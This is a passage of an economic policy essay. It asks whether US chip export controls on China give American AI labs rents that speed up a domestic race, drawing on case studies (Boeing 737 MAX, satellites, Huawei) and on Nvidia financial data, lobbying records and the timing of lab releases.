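In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, which dated from the 1960s. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. To keep part of the order, Boeing promised to put new engines on the 737. Its board approved the updated plane, the 737 MAX, that August.

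According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026), Boeing modified the 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Regulators could also certify the modified plane, the MAX, as a variant of the 737, which would save airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down to compensate. Engineers at first intended MCAS for rare situations, but during development they gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

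The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 investigation report described strong pressure at Boeing to keep up with the A320neo, including a countdown clock in a conference room where managers met. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. This gave Boeing a financial reason to play down how much MCAS changed the aircraft.

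Rivalry explains why Boeing chose an old design and why it was in a hurry, but not why MCAS relied on a single sensor, since a second one was already on the aircraft and connecting it would have cost little compared with the whole programme. It also does not explain why Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but the company kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds.

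Oversight failed too. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Barkett and colleagues describe. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. A regulator less dependent on Boeing might have caught the problem no matter how hard the two companies were competing.

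Airbus faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an old design, but the A320neo had no comparable accidents. The comparison is not exact, because the A320 stands higher off the ground and had more room for larger engines. Still, it suggests that the accidents were not inevitable, even if rivalry made a hurried redesign likely.

Boeing was not short of money either. From 2013 to early 2019, it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares, roughly twice what it spent on R&D. These buybacks came after the decision to build the MAX, so they don't prove that Boeing could have paid for a new aircraft in 2011. They do show that a company can hurry one product while handing most of its spare cash to shareholders. Extra profits from protection might likewise do little for a lab's safety work, even if the lab could easily afford more.

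### Satellites

In the mid-1990s, American companies launched many of their communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After two launches failed, engineers from the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate the causes. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had helped China improve its missiles, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites to the munitions list. From March 1999, exporters needed a State Department licence under the same rules as for weapons, and China could no longer receive or launch an American satellite.

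The rules covered parts as well as whole satellites. A French satellite containing one American component could not fly on a Chinese rocket, and selling it to any other foreign customer could mean waiting months for an American licence. European companies therefore had a reason to stop buying American parts. Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites advertised as free of American parts, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B.

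American companies lost much of their lead in commercial satellite manufacturing. Estimates vary with what is counted, but most put the American share at around two-thirds or more in the late 1990s and at half or less a decade later. European makers gained most of the difference. The export rules were probably not the only cause, since the telecom bust after 2000 cut orders for new satellites, and European manufacturers merged into larger, stronger companies during the same years.

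The makers of the controlled product lost sales, as suppliers did in the later Entity List studies. The rules also protected other countries' launch companies from Chinese competition. China's rocket makers lost almost all their Western customers, and much of that business went to Arianespace in Europe and to Russian rockets. American launch companies charged too much at the time to win many of these orders. SpaceX later won a large part of the commercial launch market, and it never had to compete with Chinese rockets for satellites containing American parts. But it won mainly by charging less than its Western and Russian rivals, so it is hard to say how much the exclusion of China helped.

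Competition among American satellite makers seems to have changed little, because the control brought them no extra profits to compete for. They had fewer foreign orders and more paperwork. There is also no clear sign that their satellites became more or less reliable.

Congress allowed the president to loosen the satellite export rules in January 2013. The government published new rules in May 2014, and that November most commercial satellites and parts returned to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. The bans on exporting satellites to China and launching them on Chinese rockets remained. By then, the United States had kept its control on China for fifteen years, and its companies had lost customers in countries the control was not aimed at.

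The satellite case suggests that home firms would gain little from a control on AI technology if foreign competitors could sell the same thing without American parts. Avoiding American chips now puts foreign developers at a considerable disadvantage. But rules that inconvenience buyers in friendly countries give them a reason to look for other suppliers, as the satellite rules did in Europe.

### Telecom equipment

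Huawei was the world's largest maker of equipment for mobile networks when the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. The American government feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt 5G networks, and wanted to cut off the supply of chips for that equipment. According to Bown, this first attempt failed because Huawei bought chips from companies in Taiwan and South Korea instead. In 2020, the United States extended its rules to foreign chip makers that used American tools and software. These companies then had to stop supplying Huawei or risk losing the tools.

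No American company made a full range of mobile network equipment, so the likely winners from restrictions on Huawei were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Several governments also restricted Huawei's equipment in their own networks. Britain, for example, decided in July 2020 to remove it from 5G networks by 2027, and the operator BT then chose Nokia and Ericsson as replacements.

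The companies' accounts show what happened to sales and R&D:

| Company | | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson (billion kronor) | Sales | 211 | 232 | 248 |
| | R&D | 39 | 42 | 54 |
| Nokia (billion euros) | Sales | 22.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| | R&D | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Huawei (billion yuan) | Sales | 721 | 637 | 862 |
| | R&D | 102 | 143 | 180 |

Neither Ericsson nor Nokia looks like a company that had received a large rent. Ericsson's sales rose by 18% between 2018 and 2024, which was less than Swedish inflation, and part of the increase came from Vonage, the American company it bought in 2022. Nokia's sales fell by 15%, partly because it sold its undersea cable business. In 2023, when network operators cut their spending, both companies announced thousands of job cuts.

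Samsung does not publish R&D figures for its network business, which is a small part of the company. That business's sales fell from about 5.4 trillion won in 2022 to about 3.8 trillion in 2023, so Samsung doesn't seem to have made lasting gains from Huawei's troubles either.

Ericsson raised its R&D spending by more than a third over the six years, while Huawei, its largest rival, was under pressure. If protection from Huawei had been the main reason, Nokia would probably have raised its spending similarly, but Nokia's R&D hardly changed. All three companies were also developing 5G equipment that they would have needed anyway.

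Huawei increased its R&D by 77%, more than either of its European rivals, as it worked to replace the American technology it had lost. Its R&D figures also include work on phones, cars and AI chips, not just networks. Its total sales fell by almost 30% in 2021, mostly because it could no longer get advanced chips for its phones. In network equipment it stayed the world's largest supplier, with about 30% of the market according to the research firm Dell'Oro, because it kept its customers in China and in many poorer countries. A control that held back Huawei's phones therefore did much less to help its competitors in network equipment.

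China also retaliated. After Sweden barred Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, Ericsson's share of a large order from China Mobile, the biggest Chinese operator, fell from about 11% to about 2%. This loss offset part of what Ericsson gained in countries that removed Huawei.

The favoured companies competed hard with one another. In September 2020, Samsung won a $6.6 billion contract with the American operator Verizon, taking business mainly from Nokia. In December 2023, AT&T chose Ericsson for a $14 billion programme and dropped Nokia as a supplier. But Huawei had never sold much to the large American operators, so the restrictions did not open up these contracts. Nokia lost ground partly because it had chosen expensive chips for its first 5G products. In October 2019, it stopped paying dividends so it could spend more on catching up.

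Nokia's decision came only months after the United States blacklisted the company's largest rival. It resembles what one would expect from a lab that has fallen behind its domestic competitors, because weakening a foreign rival does little to relieve the pressure on such a lab. There is no good evidence on whether the haste affected the security or reliability of Nokia's equipment.

### Comparing the cases

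| | Memory chips | Airliners | Satellites | Telecom equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Price floors on Japanese chips | Launch aid for Airbus | Munitions rules to deny China | Loss of chips and markets for Huawei |
| Who gained | Mostly Japanese makers, then Korean ones | Airbus, and airlines for a time | European satellite makers and non-Chinese rocket makers | Ericsson to some extent, Nokia and Samsung little |
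| What they did with the gain | Built factories, though not clearly because of the agreement | Airbus developed aircraft, as the loans required | European makers replaced American parts | Ericsson raised R&D |
| Rivalry on the favoured side | Fell among Japanese makers, then rose with Korean entry | Strong between the two remaining makers | Little sign of change | Strong, but mostly for other reasons |
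| Safety or quality | Quality stayed high | Two crashes, with failures of management and oversight | No clear change | No good evidence |

In the four cases, no control on a rival clearly set off a race among firms in the country that imposed it, but none of the cases was a good test. In the two denial cases, the main beneficiaries were in other countries. In memory chips, only two American companies were left in the market, and in airliners, Boeing's only serious competitor was foreign. The frontier AI industry is unusual in having several strong domestic firms that could all gain from holding back the same foreign rival.

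Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of government policy from those of other events at the time. Demand for memory recovered just as the price floors took effect, the telecom boom ended soon after the satellite rules began, and 5G arrived along with the restrictions on Huawei.

The choice of cases introduces another bias. The 737 MAX and the decline of Japan's memory-chip industry are famous because they ended badly. Historians have less reason to study a protected company that invested steadily and kept its products safe. A fair test would start from a full list of industries in which governments held back a foreign rival, including those where little happened afterwards.

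## Where the money goes in the AI industry

In the earlier example with two home labs, a ban cost the chip maker a sixth of its income. Nvidia, whose products the controls restrict directly, has lost most of its Chinese market for AI chips, yet its profits have multiplied.

### Nvidia's sales to China

In the year to January 2022, the last full financial year before the controls, customers billed in China and Hong Kong brought in $7.1 billion, or 26% of Nvidia's revenue. The company has since changed its method. As The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains, it now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. The annual figures here come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces Nvidia's accounts, and the half-year figures from Nvidia (2026):

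| Period | Revenue from customers with headquarters in China ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 12.4 | 177.8 | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year to January 2025, when the controls were already in force, partly because the company was selling weaker chips that complied with them. China's share of Nvidia's revenue then fell quickly, because sales there dropped while sales elsewhere rose sharply.

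Nvidia's Chinese revenue depends heavily on whether customers are counted by billing address or by headquarters. For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) gives $2.8 billion by billing address, but the figure by headquarters was $4.0 billion. Neither figure measures the AI chips that reached China. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue from customers with Chinese headquarters nearly doubled from a year earlier to $7.9 billion, but the Hopper chips that Nvidia shipped to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Most of the $7.9 billion must have come from other products, such as graphics cards or servers that Chinese manufacturers sell on to buyers elsewhere.

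Sudden rule changes have been expensive. When the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, about as much as it had earned from selling H20s earlier in the same quarter. Sales did not recover after the government reversed its decision, and came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. On that call, Huang estimated that China would otherwise be a market of about $50 billion a year.

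H200 sales have gone a little better. Nvidia wrote off another $0.4 billion in the first half of 2026, then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October before sales stopped. AsiaOne cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. By then, the Chinese government was limiting these sales at least as much as the US government was.

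Nvidia has grown despite all this. In the same quarter, it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, so its profit in three months exceeded the yearly sales Huang had hoped for in China. Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, even without data-centre sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

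### Lost sales or redirected ones

Nvidia loses little from an export ban if other buyers are waiting for its chips, and it has had many. Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that in August 2026 the company forecast 70% revenue growth for the next financial year, while demand was growing by 100%. According to VectorShift, in November 2025 cloud companies had sold out of capacity and customers were fully using even Nvidia chips two generations old. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), argues that exports therefore leave American AI companies with fewer chips.

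Finished chips are harder to redirect than the capacity to make new ones. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and American customers could buy better chips. Nvidia sold some of the leftover stock outside China in the following quarter, for a benefit that Fortune (2025) puts at $180 million, 4% of the original charge. The H200s in Hong Kong are also no use to American labs while they stay there. But if Nvidia knows in advance that it cannot sell to China, it can use the memory and factory time to make chips for other customers.

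The controls probably move some chips to American buyers, but only until suppliers would have expanded enough to meet Chinese demand as well. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it might have committed to even more if it had Chinese orders too.

There is little sign that the gain comes as lower prices. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reports that Nvidia has told customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15% from early 2027. Prices might have risen further if Chinese companies had been bidding too. But any home labs that benefit seem to do so by getting chips sooner, at prices that still leave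 most of the profit with Nvidia.

The loss of Chinese customers has not left chip research short of money, though some critics of the controls feared it would. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on R&D, 62% more than a year earlier. It returned about $46 billion to shareholders in the same period.

### A tax that Nvidia pays

Washington has tried twice to take a share of chip sales to China. In August 2025 it announced that it would receive 15% of what Nvidia and its rival AMD earned there from certain chips, but it had published no rule by the end of that month, according to Fortune. The licences for Nvidia's H200 chips use a tariff instead. The chips come from Taiwan, and the licences require them to be inspected in the United States before they go on to China. The government can therefore charge 25% when they enter the United States, which avoids the constitutional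 ban on taxing exports.

If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of chips. Nvidia's ordinary income tax for the previous quarter was $11.8 billion, almost twenty times as much.

The export tax in Spencer and Jones's model raises the foreign competitor's costs, but this tariff has not. Nvidia reports that it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to its Chinese customers and does not expect to. Perhaps Beijing's restrictions and the supply of other chips left Nvidia with too little bargaining power. The money moved from Nvidia's shareholders to the state, and domestic labs gained nothing.

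### How many months extra chips are worth

Suppose that denying compute to foreign buyers gives domestic buyers 15% more than they would otherwise have, and that domestic buyers' compute doubles every six months. The control then gives them that compute 6 × log₂(1.15) months early, or about 1.2 months.

If home buyers get 15% more chips every year, their total stock rises toward 15% above what it would have been, and their gain levels off at 1.2 months instead of adding up year after year.

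Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had doubled about every seven months since 2022. OpenAI's figures show its capacity growing at a similar rate, from about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew more slowly, by 110% in the year to October 2026, or doubling every 11 months. But revenue understates the growth in computing capacity, because each generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar.

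The number of extra chips is much less certain, and different figures suggest very different answers:

| Where the extra compute comes from | Extra compute for home buyers | Gain if compute doubles every 6 months | Every 7 months | Every 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting assumption | 15% | 1.2 months | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| The Hopper chips Nvidia sold to China in the latest quarter | 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
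| Stricter enforcement, on Rhodium Group's figures | 7.7% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Huang's $50 billion Chinese market, compared with Nvidia's current sales | 13% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| The same market, if it has grown as fast as Nvidia's sales since 2025 | 32% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Licensed Hopper sales came to $2.4 billion in the quarter, while other customers spent $105 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products. If the US government had refused the licences and the same amount of compute had gone to those other customers, they would have gained about a week.

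The enforcement figure is based on Rhodium Group's estimate that stricter enforcement would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6 times China's compute to 12 times. If the whole change came from moving chips from Chinese to American users, China would lose 46% of its compute and the United States would gain 7.7%. Rented chips may be the easiest to move, because a data centre in Malaysia that can no longer serve a Chinese lab still has its chips, and an American lab might want to rent them.

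The two calculations based on Huang's estimate assume that Nvidia could not have made any more chips for China. They also rely on Huang, who has an interest in making the lost market look large. The last calculation assumes there are neither American controls nor Chinese limits on imports, so it is of little use in judging any change that Washington is now considering.

A gain of about three weeks therefore seems a reasonable upper estimate for stricter enforcement. Some of the chips would go to banks, universities and cloud customers with no interest in frontier models. Labs also need time to turn extra compute into better models, and they need other inputs besides compute.

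The effect on China would be far larger. If its compute also doubles every seven months, losing 46% of it would set China back by about six months. The controls would widen the gap between the two countries almost entirely by slowing Chinese labs, and would speed up American labs only slightly. Because every American lab could buy some of the extra chips, even that small speedup might not change which of them leads.

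### Chinese models and prices

American labs could also earn more if their Chinese competitors had less to offer. Chinese models put pressure on prices. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, a model of similar ability. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its newer o3 model by 80%. DeepSeek was probably not the only reason, since Google was also selling cheap models and the cost of running a model was falling.

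American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. The month before, Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open models, according to AI Frontiers.

The controls could weaken this competition in the long run, because Chinese developers still depend on American chips. According to AI Frontiers, 100 of 103 Chinese models released in 2024 were trained on American hardware. Huawei made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet demand in China. Under a tighter ban, Chinese labs might release fewer or weaker models.

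But three years of controls did not stop Chinese labs from releasing models good enough for Airbnb. One reason may be distillation. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, complained to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that distillation lets Chinese labs stay close behind American ones and make up for their lack of compute. Anthropic has reason to stress what others take from it. But if the complaint is right, denying China chips protects American labs' prices less than the gap in compute would suggest.

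Some American companies also profit from Chinese models. When a cloud company runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, both companies earn money, while OpenAI and Anthropic may lose a customer. Nvidia told investors that open models promote the use of its products, and that a rule limiting its support for other developers' models could harm its business. So the labs that sell closed models would gain most from less Chinese competition, while cloud companies and chip makers could lose.

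Even if technology controls raised AI prices noticeably, the extra revenue would be small compared with the sums the labs are raising. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $20 billion in 2025. If weaker Chinese competition let it charge 5% more without losing customers, it would earn an extra $1 billion a year. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion in the company.

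### What investors pay for a protected lead

A lab could also benefit before its revenue rises, if investors expect the controls to keep Chinese rivals behind. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, selling about 7.1% of the company. If investors' confidence in the controls had raised the valuation by 5%, Anthropic could have raised the same amount by selling 6.8%, or about $650 million more by selling the same stake. Either gain would help the company but would hardly change what it could attempt.

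The effect would have to be much larger than 5% to matter, and market reactions do not suggest that it is. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025 as investors took in DeepSeek's results, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value. But investors seemed to worry mainly that labs would need fewer chips, not that American labs would lose their customers. About two months later, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round that valued it at $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation the previous October.

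Valuations also kept rising after export controls weakened. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip to China in December 2025. Two months later, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, excluding their new investment, up from $500 billion in October, and Anthropic raised $30 billion at more than twice its September valuation. Fast-growing demand for AI could have hidden a sizeable loss from weaker controls, but the labs did not need a tight chip ban to raise record sums.

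Nvidia has also become an important investor. By July 2026 it held $99 billion of equity investments in its customers, suppliers and other partners, and had promised $25 billion more. It had spent $42 billion on shares in the previous six months. It owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the profit it makes on chips returns to the labs as investment, which gives them more money to buy chips.

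The money Nvidia invests in AI labs comes from the AI boom, not from the controls. At best, Nvidia has replaced its Chinese customers with others who pay about as much, and at worst it has lost sales. It would probably have had at least as much to invest without the controls, so they are probably not increasing the labs' funding through Nvidia.

### Money, chips and power

The labs' gain from extra chips also depends on the price they pay. Chips equal to 7.7% of Nvidia's data-centre sales would cost about $33 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate. The rent is only the amount by which the chips' value to the buyers exceeds that price. If that amount were 20% of the price, a generous figure invented for illustration, the rent would be $6.6 billion a year, shared among every cloud company and lab that got some of the chips.

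For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development and the rest on serving customers. Its spending has grown a great deal since. A share of $6.6 billion would help, but it could not explain how fast the labs are building.

It might still matter if labs were desperately short of money, and in one sense some are. Nvidia believes that AI developers and smaller cloud companies want much more compute than they can secure, because they lack the credit ratings that landlords and lenders require for long contracts. Large cloud companies can sign such contracts without help, so Google and Meta are in a different position from OpenAI, which can raise $110 billion from investors and still need a guarantor for its rent.

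In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments on a campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. The leases last 20 years and cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity in 2025. Nvidia has also promised to buy up to $36 billion of capacity from cloud companies if they cannot find other customers, and is discussing plans with large investors to raise more than $500 billion for data centres.

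A denial control seems unlikely to ease this kind of constraint. The chip rules change too often to reassure a lender who commits money for 20 years. Nvidia's guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, but a few billion dollars of extra revenue from a temporary advantage over China would do little to help it get one.

Buildings and electricity take longer to supply than chips. The first data centres on the Ohio campus should open in Nvidia's financial year 2029, which begins in January 2028. In November 2025, according to VectorShift, Nvidia named power, financing, memory and chip factories as constraints on its growth. If a lab has already ordered more chips than it can power, it can't use the chips that China would have bought until it gets more electricity.

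No single limit therefore applies to all the labs. Over a few months, they are short of chips and of finished data centres to put them in, which is when denying chips to foreign rivals could help them a little. Over several years, suppliers can make more chips, but power supplies take longer to build and some labs still need better credit. Chip makers have responded to the shortage with huge new orders and long contracts. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that these contracts will last until the end of the decade.

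### What companies ask Washington for

Lobbying is indirect evidence of who expects to gain from technology controls. Companies know their own orders better than outsiders do, and they spend time and money on rules they expect to matter.

Anthropic is the strongest supporter of strict controls among the labs. Chhabra told the senators that China had plenty of energy and skilled people and lagged seriously only in compute. American chips, according to the testimony, were about four times as capable as China's best, and American companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Chhabra asked Congress to keep H200-class and better chips from China. Six days later, President Trump allowed the sale of H200-class chips there. Chhabra's reasons were military power, the spread of democratic or authoritarian values, and American leadership in AI, though Anthropic has also argued that a longer lead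 would leave room for caution.

Nvidia also cites the national interest. Huang warns about Chinese self-reliance and, Fortune reports, complains that the controls shut American companies out of the market. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

Critics accuse both Nvidia and Anthropic of acting in their own interest. In May 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling and said that American companies should concentrate on innovation. That October, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it, though his accusation was not specifically about chips. After Huang resigned in November 2026, Sacks called the departure a victory for Anthropic's allies, according to Rhodium Group. The usual charge against Nvidia, stated in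 the title of the AI Frontiers commentary, is that chip exports are good for the company and not for the country.

Both charges are plausible, but neither shows that the stated reasons are false. Nvidia's position serves its financial interest, but a company that expects Huawei to become a serious rival would also sincerely worry about anything that helps Huawei grow. Anthropic's position would help it against Chinese competitors. Yet in September 2025 it also stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The ban may have protected Anthropic from distillation, but the lost revenue suggests that it was not merely for show.

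Other companies want some controls and not others. Microsoft asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the Diffusion Rule's limits on chips for friendly countries, where it builds data centres. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon were backing the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI supported controls on China but also wanted the government to help American companies sell AI to many more countries.

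Microsoft and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act is some of the best evidence that exports to China compete with American orders. A right to buy chips first is worth little to a company that can already get all the chips it wants, but these two companies, among Nvidia's largest American customers, evidently thought the right was worth having. Nvidia called the bill a solution to a problem that did not exist, and said that it never deprived American customers in order to serve others.

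Chip supply explains Anthropic's lobbying less well. Anthropic does much of its training on chips from Google and Amazon, so it would gain less than OpenAI from Nvidia chips that controls kept from China. If the labs lobbied mainly to get more compute, we would expect OpenAI to press hardest for strict controls.

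## Whether the labs speed up or slow down when controls change

The labs' conduct after a change in the controls is more direct evidence than their lobbying. Besides the rents and relief hypotheses, there is a third, that rivalry at home dominates and the labs carry on much as before. Each makes different predictions:

| Hypothesis | After a tightening | After a loosening | When a Chinese lab suddenly gets closer |
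|---|---|---|---|
| Rents feed the race | Investment and releases speed up | They slow down | They slow down, because the expected prize shrinks |
| Relief | They slow down | They speed up | They speed up |
| Rivalry at home dominates | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Little change could also mean that rents and relief cancel each other out, so a flat record would not prove the third hypothesis.

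### Spending and release dates

The first chip rule came out on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days later. Anyone comparing the labs before and after the rule would therefore see a burst of activity that had little to do with chips. Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT within weeks, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March but had finished training it in August 2022, two months before the rule.

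Capital spending has the same problem. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta have published figures for the whole period:

| Year | Capital spending by Alphabet and Meta ($ billion) | Change | Main changes in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | | First chip rule in October |
| 2023 | 60 | −5% | Tightened in the autumn |
| 2024 | 92 | +52% | Tightened in December |
| 2025 | 164 | +78% | H20 sales halted, then allowed; H200 sales allowed in December |
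| 2026, as forecast early in the year | 290–320 | +77% to +96% | Tightened in November |

Spending fell slightly after the first tightening and rose sharply after the second. The largest planned increase followed the largest loosening. Neither rents nor relief explains all three changes, and the companies mostly give other reasons. Meta cut back in 2023 after its share price collapsed. Since then, executives at Meta and Google have cited demand for computing and the danger of falling behind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. His remark may reflect rivalry, but it could also reflect a long queue of customers.

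Releases have become more frequent under both tighter and looser rules. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-5.1 followed 14 weeks later, and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. The gaps between numbered versions exaggerate the change, since OpenAI released several other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

GPT-5.2 came out three days after President Trump allowed H200 sales to China. That timing fits the relief hypothesis, but OpenAI was already responding to competition from Google. Ten days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff because Google's Gemini 3 was drawing attention away from ChatGPT. He wanted staff to put off other projects, such as advertising, to improve ChatGPT. An OpenAI executive later said that the code red had helped with GPT-5.2 but did not determine its release date. Google's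 2022 code red was also a reaction to an American competitor.

Legal trouble can also affect when labs release models. Anthropic had to take its newest models offline in June 2026. The following month, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because they did not know what the government would allow.

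### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is a useful test in the other direction, because pressure from China rose suddenly without any loosening of the controls. A week later, as American technology shares fell, Altman called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the clearest statement by the head of an American lab that Chinese competition would change the lab's schedule.

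OpenAI may have brought some smaller products forward, but the release dates of its main models do not show that it sped up. It launched o3-mini on 31 January, having promised in December to release it at the end of January. GPT-4.5 followed in late February. GPT-5 took until August, later than Altman had suggested in February, because OpenAI found it harder than expected to combine its different kinds of model into one.

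DeepSeek seems to have had more effect on what OpenAI gave away. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. In February OpenAI began showing users more of the model's reasoning, which R1 displayed in full. Altman also conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and at the end of March the company announced that it would release one. This was one of the plainest responses to Chinese pressure, but OpenAI postponed the model twice, the second time for more safety tests, before publishing it in August.

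The other labs did not visibly change their plans. Meta announced on 24 January that it would spend $60–65 billion that year, and Google announced $75 billion on 4 February, but companies draw up such plans over months. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that it was too early to say how DeepSeek would affect infrastructure spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's results were roughly what falling costs would predict and made export controls more important. No lab responded to the prospect of smaller profits by cutting spending, which counts against the simplest version of the rents hypothesis.

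A second shock came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, as calling the American labs "clearly worried". Krikorian inferred this from their lobbying against open-weight models, not from their release plans.

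Labs released many models that summer anyway. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) marked six new entries on its chart of leading models in eight days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come out a week before K3. By September, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, but scaling01 had written in July that both models had presumably finished training. If so, K3 could have hurried the last weeks of testing, but it could not have prompted the labs to start training them.

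### The lead at home and the lead over China

Race models suggest that a lab responds most to its closest competitor. At least at the very top, the home labs are closer to one another than to Chinese labs, which makes the third hypothesis more plausible.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, though Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. According to scaling01's estimates, OpenAI's scores had been rising by about 14 points a year and Anthropic's by 18 to 25, so a two-point lead equals one to two months of progress.

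Even that small lead is within measurement error. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166 by late October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they were still the top two in November, after each had released a newer model.

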